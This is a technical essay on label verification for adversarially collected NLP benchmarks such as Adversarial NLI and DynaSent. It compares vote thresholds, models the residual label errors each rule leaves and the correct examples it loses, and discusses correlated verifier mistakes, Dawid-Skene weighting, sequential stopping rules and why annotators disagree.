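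This makes comparisons between projects unreliable, and Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing their four tasks because the models and interfaces differ. Sheng and colleagues compared their 37.7% with the 9.5% for *Adversarial NLI* and suggested that it is much easier to fool a model with questions about images. They may be right, but their writers needed 5.25 attempts on average to find a validated failure, a success rate of about 19%, so their 75,669 questions probably don't include every attempt either.

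Even for a single task, a falling rate can be hard to interpret. *Models in the Loop* reports a validated rate of 1.86% for people paid to fool a stronger question-answering model, compared with 8.8% for an older model in an earlier experiment. The paper attributes the fall mainly to the stronger model and to tighter validation, but measuring how much each contributed would require applying one rule to both sets of questions. The paper's three verifiers per question reached a kappa of only 0.46, so counting their votes differently might have changed the rate noticeably.

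### Four votes out of five

Potts and colleagues had five workers label every *DynaSent* sentence, whether or not it had fooled the model, and took any label with at least three votes as the gold label. The writer's intended label did not count as a vote. For the development and test sets, they required at least four votes out of five.

A worker wrote "Prices are basically like garage sale prices" to fool the model, which labeled it negative. Three verifiers chose positive, one neutral and one negative. The sentence has the gold label "positive" in the training data, but it could not have entered the test set. Readers who have been to a garage sale will probably take it as praise for low prices, though it could also be a complaint that the shop feels shabby.

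No label got three votes for 11% of the training sentences from real reviews and 12% of those from the second round, where workers tried to fool the model. Potts and colleagues kept these sentences and trained on the label distribution by including one copy of each sentence for every vote it received. They counted the model as fooled only when the majority chose positive, negative or neutral, because the model couldn't answer "mixed". By this standard, about 19% of the second-round sentences fooled the model.

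Dissent was common even among the sentences that passed the stricter four-out-of-five rule. The kappa was about 0.62 for the first round's development and test sets and about 0.67 for the second's. When four out of five people agree, six of the ten possible pairs match. If chance agreement is again about one third, these kappas imply that nearly two thirds of the sentences in the first round and just over half of those in the second had one dissenter. Requiring unanimity would therefore have removed most of the test set.

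Wallace and colleagues reached a similar threshold in two steps. Three people labelled each example blind, and the team kept it if all three agreed. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the team kept it only if four of the five agreed. After a two-to-one split, both extra votes therefore had to match the majority. This rule is slightly more lenient than always collecting five votes, because the team didn't collect the last two when the first three agreed. The team also removed any example that more than one person had flagged as bad.

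The team also prevented some disagreements by giving verifiers only two labels, entailed or not entailed, because people often disagree about whether to choose "contradiction" or "neutral". With these two labels, the votes on the melee weapons statement would have been unanimous.

Unusually, this experiment included a control group, whose writers worked without a model. A second group tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the team updated after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 examples, and the same acceptance rule applied to all of them.

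| Writing condition | Examples kept | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 7,684 | 70% |
| Fixed model | 7,102 | 65% |
| Updated model | 6,911 | 63% |

The rule removed 30% of the examples written without any attempt to fool a model, and five to seven percentage points more of those written adversarially. Most of the examples that a strict rule removes may therefore have little to do with adversarial writing, and a builder who reports only the share removed from an adversarial set can't tell. The comparison probably understates the effect of adversarial writing on actual candidates, because the adversarial groups' totals also include examples that the model got right.

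### Why test data get stricter rules

A training set can tolerate some wrong labels because a model learns from patterns across many examples. Disagreement can even be useful in training, since Potts and colleagues found that training on all five votes consistently gave slightly better models than training on the majority label. But in a test set, a model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a mislabeled example and gains one if it repeats the mistake.

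Test sets are also much smaller than training sets, so extra votes are affordable. *Adversarial NLI* has 162,865 training examples but only 3,200 test examples. Wallace and colleagues collected 15 labels for each example in their researchers' test set and dropped any example that fewer than ten workers labeled correctly.

Wrong test labels also matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent errors. In 2019, the best model that Nie and colleagues trained got 55% of their combined test set right, so a few percent of wrong labels would have accounted for only a small share of its errors.

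Evidence from image benchmarks suggests that human checks help after filtering for examples a model gets wrong, although nobody wrote those examples to fool a model. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong and that people then selected as clear pictures of single objects. When Guo applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, without the human selection, 24% of the remaining pictures had wrong labels. One annotator who checked a sample of the released ImageNet-A found that 10% had wrong labels. The two sets of photographs come from different sources, so the human selection may not explain the whole difference.

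Guo's results also suggest that wrong labels may not change model rankings much. In ImageNet-Hard, another set of pictures that a model had failed, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring models on these photographs against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. A builder who only wants to know which model is better may therefore not need a very strict rule, though there is more reason to use one when measuring how often a model really fails.

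### Rules since 2025

The two-plus-one pattern is still in use. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced passages in reading tests with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. Two people judged whether a reader could still find the correct answer in 210 edited passages on which at least one model had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. A third person decided when they disagreed. The annotators judged 86% of the examples valid, with a Cohen's kappa (kappa for two annotators) of 0.77. The other 14% of apparent failures were invalid, even though nobody had made the edits to fool a model.

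Small expert teams often discuss disagreements instead of collecting more votes. For *MVI-Bench* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about misleading images, three trained experts wrote the questions and others reviewed them independently. Reviewers had to confirm that the images were misleading in the intended way, the question was unambiguous and the answer was correct. They disagreed on about 5% of the examples, discussed those, and discarded any on which they couldn't reach consensus. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025), which isn't an adversarial benchmark, used a similar rule for labelling the physical properties of objects that robots might handle. Two annotators had to agree on each label. If they didn't, a senior annotator resolved the disagreement or the team dropped the label.

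At the lenient end, *BARC-Bench* (2026) relies on one additional reviewer. It tests AI agents on reasonable requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out carelessly. The reviewer saw only tasks that had passed a difficulty check and an initial quality check, and removed two, leaving 63 hand-written tasks. There may have been few faults left to find, because the team had already revised tasks and scoring instructions after watching agents attempt them, but a reviewer who accepts tasks too readily would produce the same high pass rate.

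A much higher threshold can also give a high pass rate. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice missing or contradictory evidence in spreadsheets, and whether they still find the right answer after harmless changes to a table. Language models made the changes, and a program and another model screened the results. Members of a panel of ten experts then voted, and the team kept an example only if at least 90% of the votes on it called it valid. An example with fewer than ten votes therefore needed a unanimous vote. About 86% of the candidates passed, leaving 2,340 examples.

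Wallace and colleagues kept only 63 to 65% of their adversarial examples, even though their threshold was lower. The difference probably has more to do with what the voters saw than with the threshold. Shi and colleagues' experts received examples that software had already screened, together with a record of how the models had made each change. Wallace and colleagues' workers saw whatever the writers had submitted, without the intended label. The threshold alone is therefore a poor guide to how strict a rule is in practice.

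A high pass rate also makes agreement hard to measure. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) describes a test with deliberately distorted tables. A language model first judged 3,891 altered samples and passed 1,195. People later judged 640 samples and accepted 506. On 100 samples with at least two human judgements, annotators agreed 83% of the time, but the average Cohen's kappa was only 0.11. The researchers preferred another measure, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.79.

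Kappa and AC1 estimate chance agreement differently. If annotators accept a share $p$ of the samples, chance agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ under kappa and $2p(1-p)$ under AC1. When $p$ is close to 1, kappa's estimate is very high and AC1's is very low. All three published figures fit if annotators accepted about 89% of these samples. In that case, two annotators would both accept about 81 of 100 samples, split on 17 and both reject only 2. They agreed that most samples were fine but hardly agreed on which ones were bad. An acceptance rule has to identify the bad ones, so the low kappa matters more here. Where only one person judged a sample, acceptance may have depended heavily on who that person was.

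Some benchmark builders require models to confirm the label before people see an example. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tests whether models make the same decisions after changes to a text or picture. For most kinds of change, two outside language models answer each altered task without seeing the reference answer, and both must match it. The team then favours the examples that fool the most target models, and people make the final decision on every altered text. The model check removes tasks that the alteration has made impossible, with little effort. But, like other checks by models, it also discards valid tasks that expose a weakness the checking models share with the target models.

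The table below lists the rules roughly from lenient to strict. The yields don't all have the same basis. For example, Nie et al. and Sheng et al. checked only apparent model failures, while Wallace et al. checked everything people wrote.

| Source | Rule | Votes per item | Split votes | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *BARC-Bench* | One extra reviewer approves | 1 | Cannot occur | 63 of 65 |
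| Bartolo and colleagues | One verifier gives the writer's answer | 3 | Accepted if one answer matches | 88%, 85% and 83% as the model improved |
| Sheng and colleagues | Majority finds the model wrong and the question valid | 2 or 3 | Third vote decides | 28,522 of 33,074 (86%) |
| Wu and colleagues | Majority can still find the answer | 2 or 3 | Third vote decides | 86% of 210 |
| Nie and colleagues | Two verifiers confirm the writer's label | 2 or 3 | Third vote; examples with an overruled label go to training only; discarded if no two agree | 51% of candidates |
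| Potts and colleagues, training | Three of five agree | 5 | Without a majority, kept as a label distribution | 89% and 88% have a majority label |
| *MVI-Bench* | Reviewers reach consensus | At least 2 | Discussed, then discarded without consensus | About 5% disputed |
| Wallace and colleagues | First three agree, or four of five | 3 or 5 | Two more votes, then discarded below four | 70%, 65% and 63% by writing condition |
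| Potts and colleagues, development and test | Four of five agree | 5 | Excluded if fewer than four agree | 8,640 sentences, balanced by label |
| Shi and colleagues | At least 90% of votes say valid | Up to 10 | Discarded below 90% | About 86%, or 2,340 examples |

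## Calculating how many confirmations are enough

Published rules ask for anything from a single approval to nine votes in ten, and their yields don't show how many wrong labels each one lets through. Three numbers are enough to calculate this: the share $w$ of candidates with a wrong label, the probability $a$ that a correct label passes the rule, and the probability $b$ that a wrong label passes. Of all candidates, a share $(1-w)a$ are correct and pass, and a share $wb$ are wrong and pass. So

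$$\text{share of wrong labels left} = \frac{w\,b}{w\,b + (1-w)\,a}$$

The rule also loses a share $1-a$ of the correct examples.

### What each rule leaves and loses

In the earlier case, the model is right 90% of the time and one candidate in three has a wrong label. Suppose each verifier works blind, picks the right one of three labels 80% of the time, and picks each of the two wrong labels 10% of the time. Suppose also that the verifiers' mistakes are unrelated. A verifier then confirms a correct label with probability 0.8, and confirms a wrong label only by making the same mistake as the writer, which has probability 0.1.

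With two verifiers and a tie-breaker, a correct label passes if both of the first two confirm it, or if one of them does and the third agrees:

$$a = 0.8^2 + 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.896$$

Replacing 0.8 with 0.1 in the same sum gives $b = 0.028$, the probability that a wrong label is confirmed. With both probabilities, the formula gives a benchmark with 1.5% wrong labels. In the earlier example, about 851 of the 950 true failures and 13 of the 475 mislabelled candidates would enter the benchmark.

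| Rule | Correct label passes | Wrong label passes | Wrong labels left | Correct examples lost | Average votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of three | 99.2% | 27.1% | 12% | 1% | 1.7 |
| One of one | 80.0% | 10.0% | 5.9% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Two plus a tie-breaker | 89.6% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Two of two | 64.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.86% | 0.45% | 6% | 3.5 |
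| First three, or four of five | 75.8% | 0.13% | 0.08% | 24% | 3.2 |
| Four of five | 73.7% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 26% | 3.6 |

The last column assumes that the builder collects votes one at a time and stops once the remaining votes can't change the outcome. Under the two-of-two rule, for example, a refusal from the first verifier makes the second vote unnecessary.

Requiring two confirmations out of two loses more than a third of the correct examples. Adding a tie-breaker recovers most of them but doubles the share of wrong labels. Requiring three of five keeps more correct examples than the tie-breaker, with a smaller share of wrong labels, and needs about one more vote per candidate. Requiring four of five is harder to justify on these assumptions, because compared with three of five it would remove about 4 wrong labels from the 1,425 candidates and discard another 195 correct examples.

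Verifiers confirm 80% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones, so each confirmation multiplies the odds that a label is correct by 8. They refuse to confirm 90% of wrong labels and 20% of correct ones, so each refusal divides the odds by 4.5. Before any votes, the odds that the label is correct are 2 to 1. One confirmation raises them to 16 to 1, and a second raises them to 128 to 1. After one confirmation and one refusal, the odds are only about 3.6 to 1, and a third vote in favour raises them to about 28 to 1.

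The 1.5% error rate that remains under the tie-breaker rule is therefore an average over two groups. Of the examples that the first two verifiers both confirmed, 0.8% are mislabeled, compared with 3.4% of those accepted on the third vote. If the benchmark's builder releases the individual votes, users can exclude the examples that needed a third vote.

### When the assumptions change

With a better model, a larger share of candidate labels are wrong before verification, so the same rule leaves more wrong labels. For the 98% model, the odds that a candidate's label is wrong are about 2.6 to one. The tie-breaker rule then leaves 7.5% of accepted labels wrong, requiring three confirmations out of five leaves 2.3%, and requiring four out of five leaves 0.16%. To keep wrong labels below 1%, a rule must be about 50 times as likely to pass a correct label as a wrong one for the 90% model, and about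 260 times as likely for the 98% model. Requiring two confirmations out of two is enough for the 90% model but not for the 98% model.

The number of possible labels also matters. If there are only two, every verifier who errs on a mislabelled example confirms the writer's mistake, so $b$ for a single vote is 0.2. With the same starting share of wrong labels, the tie-breaker rule then leaves 5.5% of confirmed labels wrong. The rule that Wallace and colleagues used, three unanimous votes or four of five, leaves 0.8% wrong. This partly justifies their strictness, since they had merged three labels into two.

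With free answers, by contrast, wrong answers seldom coincide. If a verifier matches a wrong answer only 1% of the time, the one-of-three rule that Bartolo and colleagues used leaves 1.5% of labels wrong instead of 12%.

Strict rules lose the most correct examples when verifiers are less accurate. At 70% accuracy, the tie-breaker rule leaves 3.7% wrong labels and loses 22% of the correct examples, while four of five loses 47%. At 90% accuracy, the tie-breaker rule leaves 0.4% and loses 3%, so a builder would have little reason to collect more votes.

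### Estimating verifiers' accuracy from published agreement

Builders often don't know how accurate their verifiers are, because measuring it requires examples with labels that are beyond doubt. Published agreement figures allow a rough estimate. In the development and test sets of *Adversarial NLI*, between 28% and 32% of the examples needed a third vote. If $s$ is that share, the earlier formula for agreement simplifies to

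$$\kappa = 1 - s$$

Kappa in these sets is simply the share of examples that both of the first two verifiers confirmed.

Now suppose that verifiers are right with probability $p$, independently of each other, and ignore the few wrong labels that pass. A correct example passes on the first two votes with probability $p^2$, and on the third with probability $2p^2(1-p)$. Setting the second group's share of the total equal to $1-\kappa$ and solving for $p$ gives

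$$p = \frac{3\kappa - 1}{2\kappa}$$

The three rounds' kappas of 0.721, 0.691 and 0.679 imply accuracies of about 81%, 78% and 76%. Accounting for the wrong labels that pass would raise each accuracy by about one percentage point.

This estimate is inferred from published totals, and it is lower than the 84 to 86% of votes that matched the writer's label. Examples that both of the first two verifiers got wrong never reach the test set, so the remaining votes overstate the verifiers' accuracy. This selection inflates kappa even more. Verifiers who are right 80% of the time would agree with each other at a kappa of only 0.49 on unselected candidates, but at 0.71 on examples that have passed the tie-breaker rule. A finished benchmark can therefore have a kappa around 0.7 even with fairly ordinary verifiers.

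The share of candidates that passed can now be turned into an estimate of how many had wrong labels. If a share $r$ of candidates pass, then $r = (1-w)a + wb$, and

$$w = \frac{a - r}{a - b}$$

The error rates that Nie and colleagues report before and after verification give $r$ for each round.

| Round | Implied verifier accuracy | Candidates that passed | Implied wrong labels before verification | Implied wrong labels left |
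| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81% | 62% | 32% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 78% | 49% | 46% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 76% | 49% | 45% | 3.5% |

The share is close to the worked example's one third in the first round and higher in the later rounds, which used stronger models. "Wrong" here covers everything that verifiers failed to confirm at their usual rate, including ambiguous statements. The estimate assumes that verifiers were as accurate on the candidates that ended up in the training data as on those in the test set. It also assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

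### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The idea that many fallible votes add up to a reliable one goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it in modern form. If a group decides by majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being correct, then the probability that the majority is correct rises with group size (counting only odd sizes) and approaches 1.

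For voters who are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2%, and a majority of nine 98.0%. Adding two voters to an odd-sized group changes the result only if the majority was ahead by one vote and both new voters vote against it. With 80% accuracy, this corrects a wrong majority four times as often as it overturns a right one, so the larger group is right more often. If voters were right less than half the time, adding more would make the majority less accurate.

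Verifiers who can't see each other's answers aren't necessarily independent. According to the encyclopedia entry, people who never interact can still have reasons to make the same errors, such as shared misleading evidence. Blind verifiers all read the same sentence, so if an awkward double negative led the writer to the wrong label, it will probably mislead some of them too.

One way out is to consider each example separately, since two strangers' answers about a particular sentence may well be unrelated. But then the assumption that each reader is more likely to be right than wrong fails on some sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for such cases. Larger groups still do better, provided that readers are more often competent than not in a suitable sense, but their accuracy now approaches, instead of 1, the probability that the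 evidence favors the correct label plus half the probability that it favors neither label.

Suppose whatever misled the writer can also mislead the verifiers, so that each verifier confirms 50% of wrong labels instead of 10%, but still confirms 80% of correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong labels left if verifiers confirm 10% of them | If verifiers confirm 50% of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of three | 12% | 31% |
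| One of one | 5.9% | 24% |
| Two plus a tie-breaker | 1.5% | 22% |
| Three of five | 0.45% | 21% |
| Two of two | 0.8% | 16% |
| Four of five | 0.03% | 11% |

A majority of five is hardly better than a single verifier here. No majority of any size would bring the share of wrong labels below 20%, because half the wrong labels always pass. Only a higher threshold helps, and it needs many votes to avoid rejecting too many correct examples. Requiring 14 confirmations out of 20 would leave about 3% wrong labels and lose 9% of the correct examples. That 3% is still twice the share that two verifiers and a tie-breaker leave when mistakes are unrelated.

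Shared mistakes can do damage even if the average verifier's accuracy is unchanged. Suppose one wrong label in ten fools every verifier and the other nine fool none. A single verifier still confirms 10% of wrong labels, so requiring one confirmation leaves 5.9% of accepted examples mislabeled, as in the first table. Requiring four confirmations out of five now leaves 6.4%, because the extra votes remove none of the wrong labels that fool everyone and lose some correct examples.

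The totals from *Adversarial NLI* don't rule out verifiers often repeating the writer's mistake. For the third round, assuming that errors are spread evenly gave 3.5% wrong labels in the test set. But the kappa and pass rate would be the same if verifiers were right 80% of the time, half of all candidates had wrong labels, and every verifier who erred on one of those repeated the writer's mistake. About 11% of the accepted labels would then be wrong. The pass rates do limit how common such mistakes could be. If each verifier had a 50% chance of accepting every wrong label, at least half of the candidates would have passed, and slightly fewer did in the last two rounds.

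One way to measure the loss is to convert correlated votes into a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey sampling:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of voters and $\phi$ is the average correlation between two voters' mistakes. If $\phi = 0$, every vote counts in full, and if $\phi = 1$, the whole group is worth one vote. No matter how many voters there are, the group is never worth more than $1/\phi$ votes.

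Kohli applied this to inference examples that 100 people had labelled, taking the majority label as correct. Nine language models, whose mistakes were strongly correlated, were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. Kohli estimated that ten human labels drawn for each example were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes depending on the dataset. That implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, so by the same formula five people would be worth three to four votes.

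Such a figure is still too optimistic for setting an acceptance rule, because it averages over all examples, while the rule depends on how often the label is wrong when nearly everyone agrees. When all nine models gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same error rates.

### Verifiers of unequal skill

Counting votes gives careful and careless verifiers equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The method was developed with medical records in mind, but it has become a standard way to combine crowd workers' labels. It uses estimates of the workers' accuracy to calculate how probable each label is for each item, then uses those probabilities to estimate the workers'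 accuracy again, and repeats.

Suppose verifiers A, B and C each label the same 100 statements as entailed or not entailed, with both answers equally common. All three agree on 49 statements. C is the only one to disagree on 33, A on 9, and B on 9.

The method can start by assuming that the majority label is correct. A and B then each match it on 91 statements and C on 67. On the nine statements where A disagrees with B and C, A and B look equally reliable, so their votes cancel out and only C's is left. C appears to be right 67% of the time, so the majority label on these statements is only 67% likely to be correct. The same is true of the nine statements where B disagrees with A and C. Counting the majority label as two-thirds correct on both sets lowers C's estimated accuracy to about 61%, which makes those labels even less certain. After a few more rounds, the estimates settle at 90%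 for A, 90% for B and 60% for C.

| Votes | Statements | Probability that the majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree | 49 | 99% |
| C disagrees | 33 | 98% |
| A disagrees | 9 | 60% |
| B disagrees | 9 | 60% |

A plain two-out-of-three rule treats all 51 split votes the same way. With these estimates, a builder could accept the 33 where only C disagreed and ask more people about the other 18.

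The example uses a single accuracy for each verifier. The full method instead estimates a table of the probability of each answer given each true label, so it can detect a verifier who habitually answers "neutral" when the truth is "contradiction". Estimating these tables takes a lot of data. With the four labels of *DynaSent*, the method must estimate 12 separate probabilities for each verifier, and the median first-round verifier labelled only 45 sentences.

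The method also assumes that a worker performs consistently across items, as *Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (2017) points out. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) suggests otherwise. It analysed 250,000 answers from Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform and sorted both workers and tasks into nine groups. On the easiest tasks, the worst workers' error rate was only 4 percentage points higher than the best workers', but on the hardest it was 50 points higher. Since adversarial candidates tend to be hard, it probably matters more who checks them than for ordinary data. A verifier's record on easy items is also a poor guide to how they will do on hard ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative model, GLAD, with one ability score per annotator and one difficulty score per item. It needs fewer parameters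 but can't represent a tendency to confuse two particular labels.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves how fast the method's estimates of the true labels converge, and shows that it also estimates workers' abilities accurately. Both results depend on the method's assumptions, including, again, that workers' mistakes are unrelated once the true label is given.

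The same votes from A, B and C could have a different explanation. Suppose C is right 90% of the time, and A and B are each right 60% of the time but share most of their mistakes, perhaps because they learned the task from the same poor example. If A and B are both right on 51% of the statements, both wrong on 31% and divided on the rest, the expected numbers are again 49, 33, 9 and 9. In that case, C is right on about 28 of the 33 statements on which C stands alone, but Dawid and Skene's method would rank C as the weakest verifier and overrule C on all 33.

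*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three language models, two of which have similar training data and prompts. A calculation that assumes independence gives the opposite label from the correct calculation, even though it uses the right accuracy for every model. In practice the method may not improve on a simple majority. With Kohli's nine models, it was right on 70.7% of the items in one dataset, compared with 72.0% for the majority, and on 89.5% in another, compared with 88.7%.

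The votes fit both explanations for A, B and C equally well. A few dozen questions with known answers could separate the two, as long as they resemble the candidate examples. C would get about 90% of them right under one explanation and 60% under the other.

### Stopping when the votes are clear

A fixed number of votes is wasteful, since some candidates are clear after two and others are still in doubt after five. The classical solution is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It updates the odds between two hypotheses after each observation and stops once the odds cross an upper or lower limit. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends the test to crowd labels and adds a method for choosing which worker to ask next.

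The odds from the worked example show how this would work for a benchmark. Suppose the builder wants at least 99 to one odds that a label is correct, and will pay for at most four votes. If the first two votes are confirmations, the odds are 128 to one and the builder accepts the candidate. If both are refusals, the odds fall to about one to ten and the builder drops it. After one confirmation and one refusal, the odds are 3.6 to one. One more confirmation raises them only to 28 to one, but two more raise them to 228 to one, which is enough. If either of the next two votes is a refusal, the candidate can't reach the target within four votes, so the builder stops.

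This rule leaves 0.7% wrong labels, loses 16% of the correct examples and uses about 2.5 votes per candidate. Compared with the usual tie-breaker, it halves the share of wrong labels for roughly one extra vote per five candidates, but loses more of the correct examples. The builder could recover some of them by raising the limit on votes.

To use these odds, a builder has to know how accurate the verifiers are. Abraham and colleagues avoid that with a rule that looks only at the margin between the two leading answers. After $t$ votes, it stops if

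$$|V_A - V_B| \ge C\sqrt{t} - \varepsilon t$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the numbers of votes for the two answers. A larger $C$ buys more certainty with more votes. The square root is there because the margin between two equally popular answers typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ through luck alone. The term $\varepsilon t$ lowers the bar as votes accumulate, so that the rule doesn't spend a fortune on items that divide people almost evenly.

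With $C = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, and ignoring the rule's random rounding, the required margin is 1.7 after two votes, 2.2 after four and 2.4 after five. Two matching votes are therefore enough to stop. If the first two votes differ, two to one and three to one are not enough, but four to one is. The required margin peaks at about 2.8 after 14 votes and then falls, so a narrow lead is eventually enough.

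Abraham and colleagues tested the rule on 800 textual entailment items, each with ten existing labels. The majority of all ten labels was wrong on about 11% of the items, and the adaptive rule had about the same error rate with around six labels per item. In simulations based on the Microsoft data, the rule improved further when it gave better workers' votes more weight the longer an item went undecided, because a long delay suggests that the item is hard.

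They define the correct answer as the one workers are most likely to give. This is reasonable for many purposes, but the rule can then only reduce the number of votes needed to find the crowd's answer. An example that fools nearly everyone quickly gets two confirmations of the wrong label, so the rule stops early on some of the examples that most need another look.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse what happens as a checker collects more votes on a label. In their model, each judge says whether a proposed label is right, and a shared bias may push every judge towards saying yes. Suppose judges normally approve correct labels 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. A calculation that ignores the bias multiplies the odds that the label is correct by four for each approval and divides them by four for each refusal. If the bias leads judges to approve a particular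 wrong label 60% of the time, ten votes will typically include about six approvals and four refusals, and the calculation will raise the odds sixteenfold. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the bias makes judges approve a wrong label more than half the time, the calculated probability that the label is correct approaches 1 as votes accumulate.

A calculation that allows for the bias avoids false certainty, but it may show that no number of confirmations is enough. If the bias makes judges approve a wrong label 80% of the time, exactly as often as an unbiased judge approves a correct one, approvals can't be used to distinguish the two cases. With starting odds of two to one that a label is correct and a 10% chance that the bias is present, the estimated probability that the label is correct levels off at about 95% as approvals accumulate.

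Another kind of check can resolve it. Yang and colleagues show that asking for a fresh label provides new information if the bias affects fresh labeling more or less than it affects approving an existing label. A builder whose verifiers saw the existing label could therefore learn more from one blind verifier, who doesn't see it, than from several more approvals. If the verifiers were already blind, someone with different training might serve the same purpose.

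In simulations with two kinds of bias and a heavy penalty for errors, each label started with a 50% chance of being correct. The naive calculation accepted a wrong label in 15.2% of cases, and the method of Yang and colleagues did so in 4.5%. When the starting chance was 70%, the rates were 10.9% and 8.0%. The simulated votes came from the method's own model, and the strength of each bias was known in advance. A benchmark builder would have to estimate those strengths, which again requires some examples whose labels are certain.

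## Deciding what to do when verifiers disagree

The calculations in the previous section assume that every candidate has one correct label, so verifiers disagree only when someone has made a mistake. That is often true, but an example can also support two labels, or the guidelines may be unclear about how strictly to read it. More votes help only with mistakes, so a benchmark builder needs to know why the verifiers disagreed before choosing a remedy.

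### Finding the cause

| Evidence | A slip | An ambiguous example | An unclear guideline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same person labels it again weeks later | The label usually changes | The label usually stays | The label stays until the guideline changes |
| The verifier's written reason | Doesn't fit the text or the label | Fits one sensible reading | Fits the text but applies another standard |
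| Where the splits fall | Scattered | On particular examples | Between the same two labels, on many examples |

An annotator's written reason can make a mistake immediately obvious. In one example from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the passage describes people who made little effort to convert locals to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The statement is that the Jesuit presence helped convert the locals. One annotator chose both contradiction and entailment, which the instructions allowed. The reason given for entailment was that both texts suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither text has a speaker, so the annotator had probably entered a reason meant for another example.

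The annotators' later review of the reasons revealed at least one error in 188 of the 500 examples. By the same test, 25% of the contradiction labels, 20% of the entailment labels and 6% of the neutral labels were errors. Neutral labels may be easier to defend because "neutral" means only that the text leaves the question open.

This diagnosis takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes per example for all four combined. Most builders could spend that long only on split votes. Software might reduce the work. In 2024, GPT-4 found the errors better than the other programs Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried, but worse than people did. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write and check the reasons. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but they may still miss an error if they share the weakness that the writer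 exploited.

Unclear guidelines are easier to spot across many examples than in a single one. ChaosNLI (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) has enough votes to show such patterns, with 100 new labels for each of its inference examples, on which earlier annotators had not agreed well. Among the 3,113 examples with the usual three labels, neutral was the most common majority label where fewer than 80% of the annotators agreed and the least common where all of them agreed.

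Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, attribute disagreement between annotators to the definition of "neutral". Some projects tell annotators that a neutral statement "might be correct", while *Adversarial NLI* uses "neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect". A statement that is very probably but not certainly true could reasonably get different labels under the two instructions.

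Nighojkar and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for choosing neutral. An annotator may find no strong reason for entailment or contradiction, or may find strong reasons for both. In their example of the second case, the label depends on which way two embracing people are facing. In an ordinary hug they face opposite directions, but if one hugs the other from behind, they face the same way. The original annotators disagreed so much that this example has no gold label in the dataset.

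Annotators can also disagree about whether two sentences describe the same thing. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example that pairs a passage about a black race car starting up in front of a crowd with the statement that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five original annotators chose contradiction, which makes sense if both sentences describe the same scene, but the answer is neutral if they don't.

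Chen and colleagues examined 500 examples from each of ChaosNLI's two main sources and found unclear reference in about 47% of one set and 46% of the other. ChaosNLI did not instruct its annotators to assume a common scene. How much disagreement the unclear reference caused is less certain. Chen and colleagues write that people separate contradiction from neutral better when the reference is clear, but the correlations in their table indicate the opposite.

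### Split and unanimous votes in *Adversarial NLI*

In each of the following three examples from *Adversarial NLI*, two verifiers confirmed the writer's label and one did not. An acceptance rule therefore treats the examples alike, although the causes of the disagreement seem to differ.

The statement about melee weapons is ambiguous because the passage suggests that these weapons are no good at range but doesn't quite say so. Verifiers on both sides could give a sound reason for their label and would probably choose it again a month later.

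Another passage describes an Indian politician whose brother was a novelist, and the statement says the brother was both a novelist and a politician. The writer chose neutral because the passage doesn't say whether the brother was also in politics. The dissenting verifier chose entailment, probably after mixing up the two men, and a second look would likely correct the mistake.

The third passage quotes someone saying that if they can't pay staff on October 19, they will definitely be able to a week later. The statement is that the company will miss the first date and pay on the second. The writer chose neutral because of the "if", and the dissenter chose contradiction. A guideline could specify how to label a statement that presents a possibility as a fact.

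The benchmark's labels don't seem to follow one standard here. In another example, a biker collides with a lamppost, and the statement is that the lamppost was stationary. The writer chose entailment because lampposts "don't typically move", and both verifiers agreed. A reader as strict as the writer of the payroll example would have chosen neutral, as the model did.

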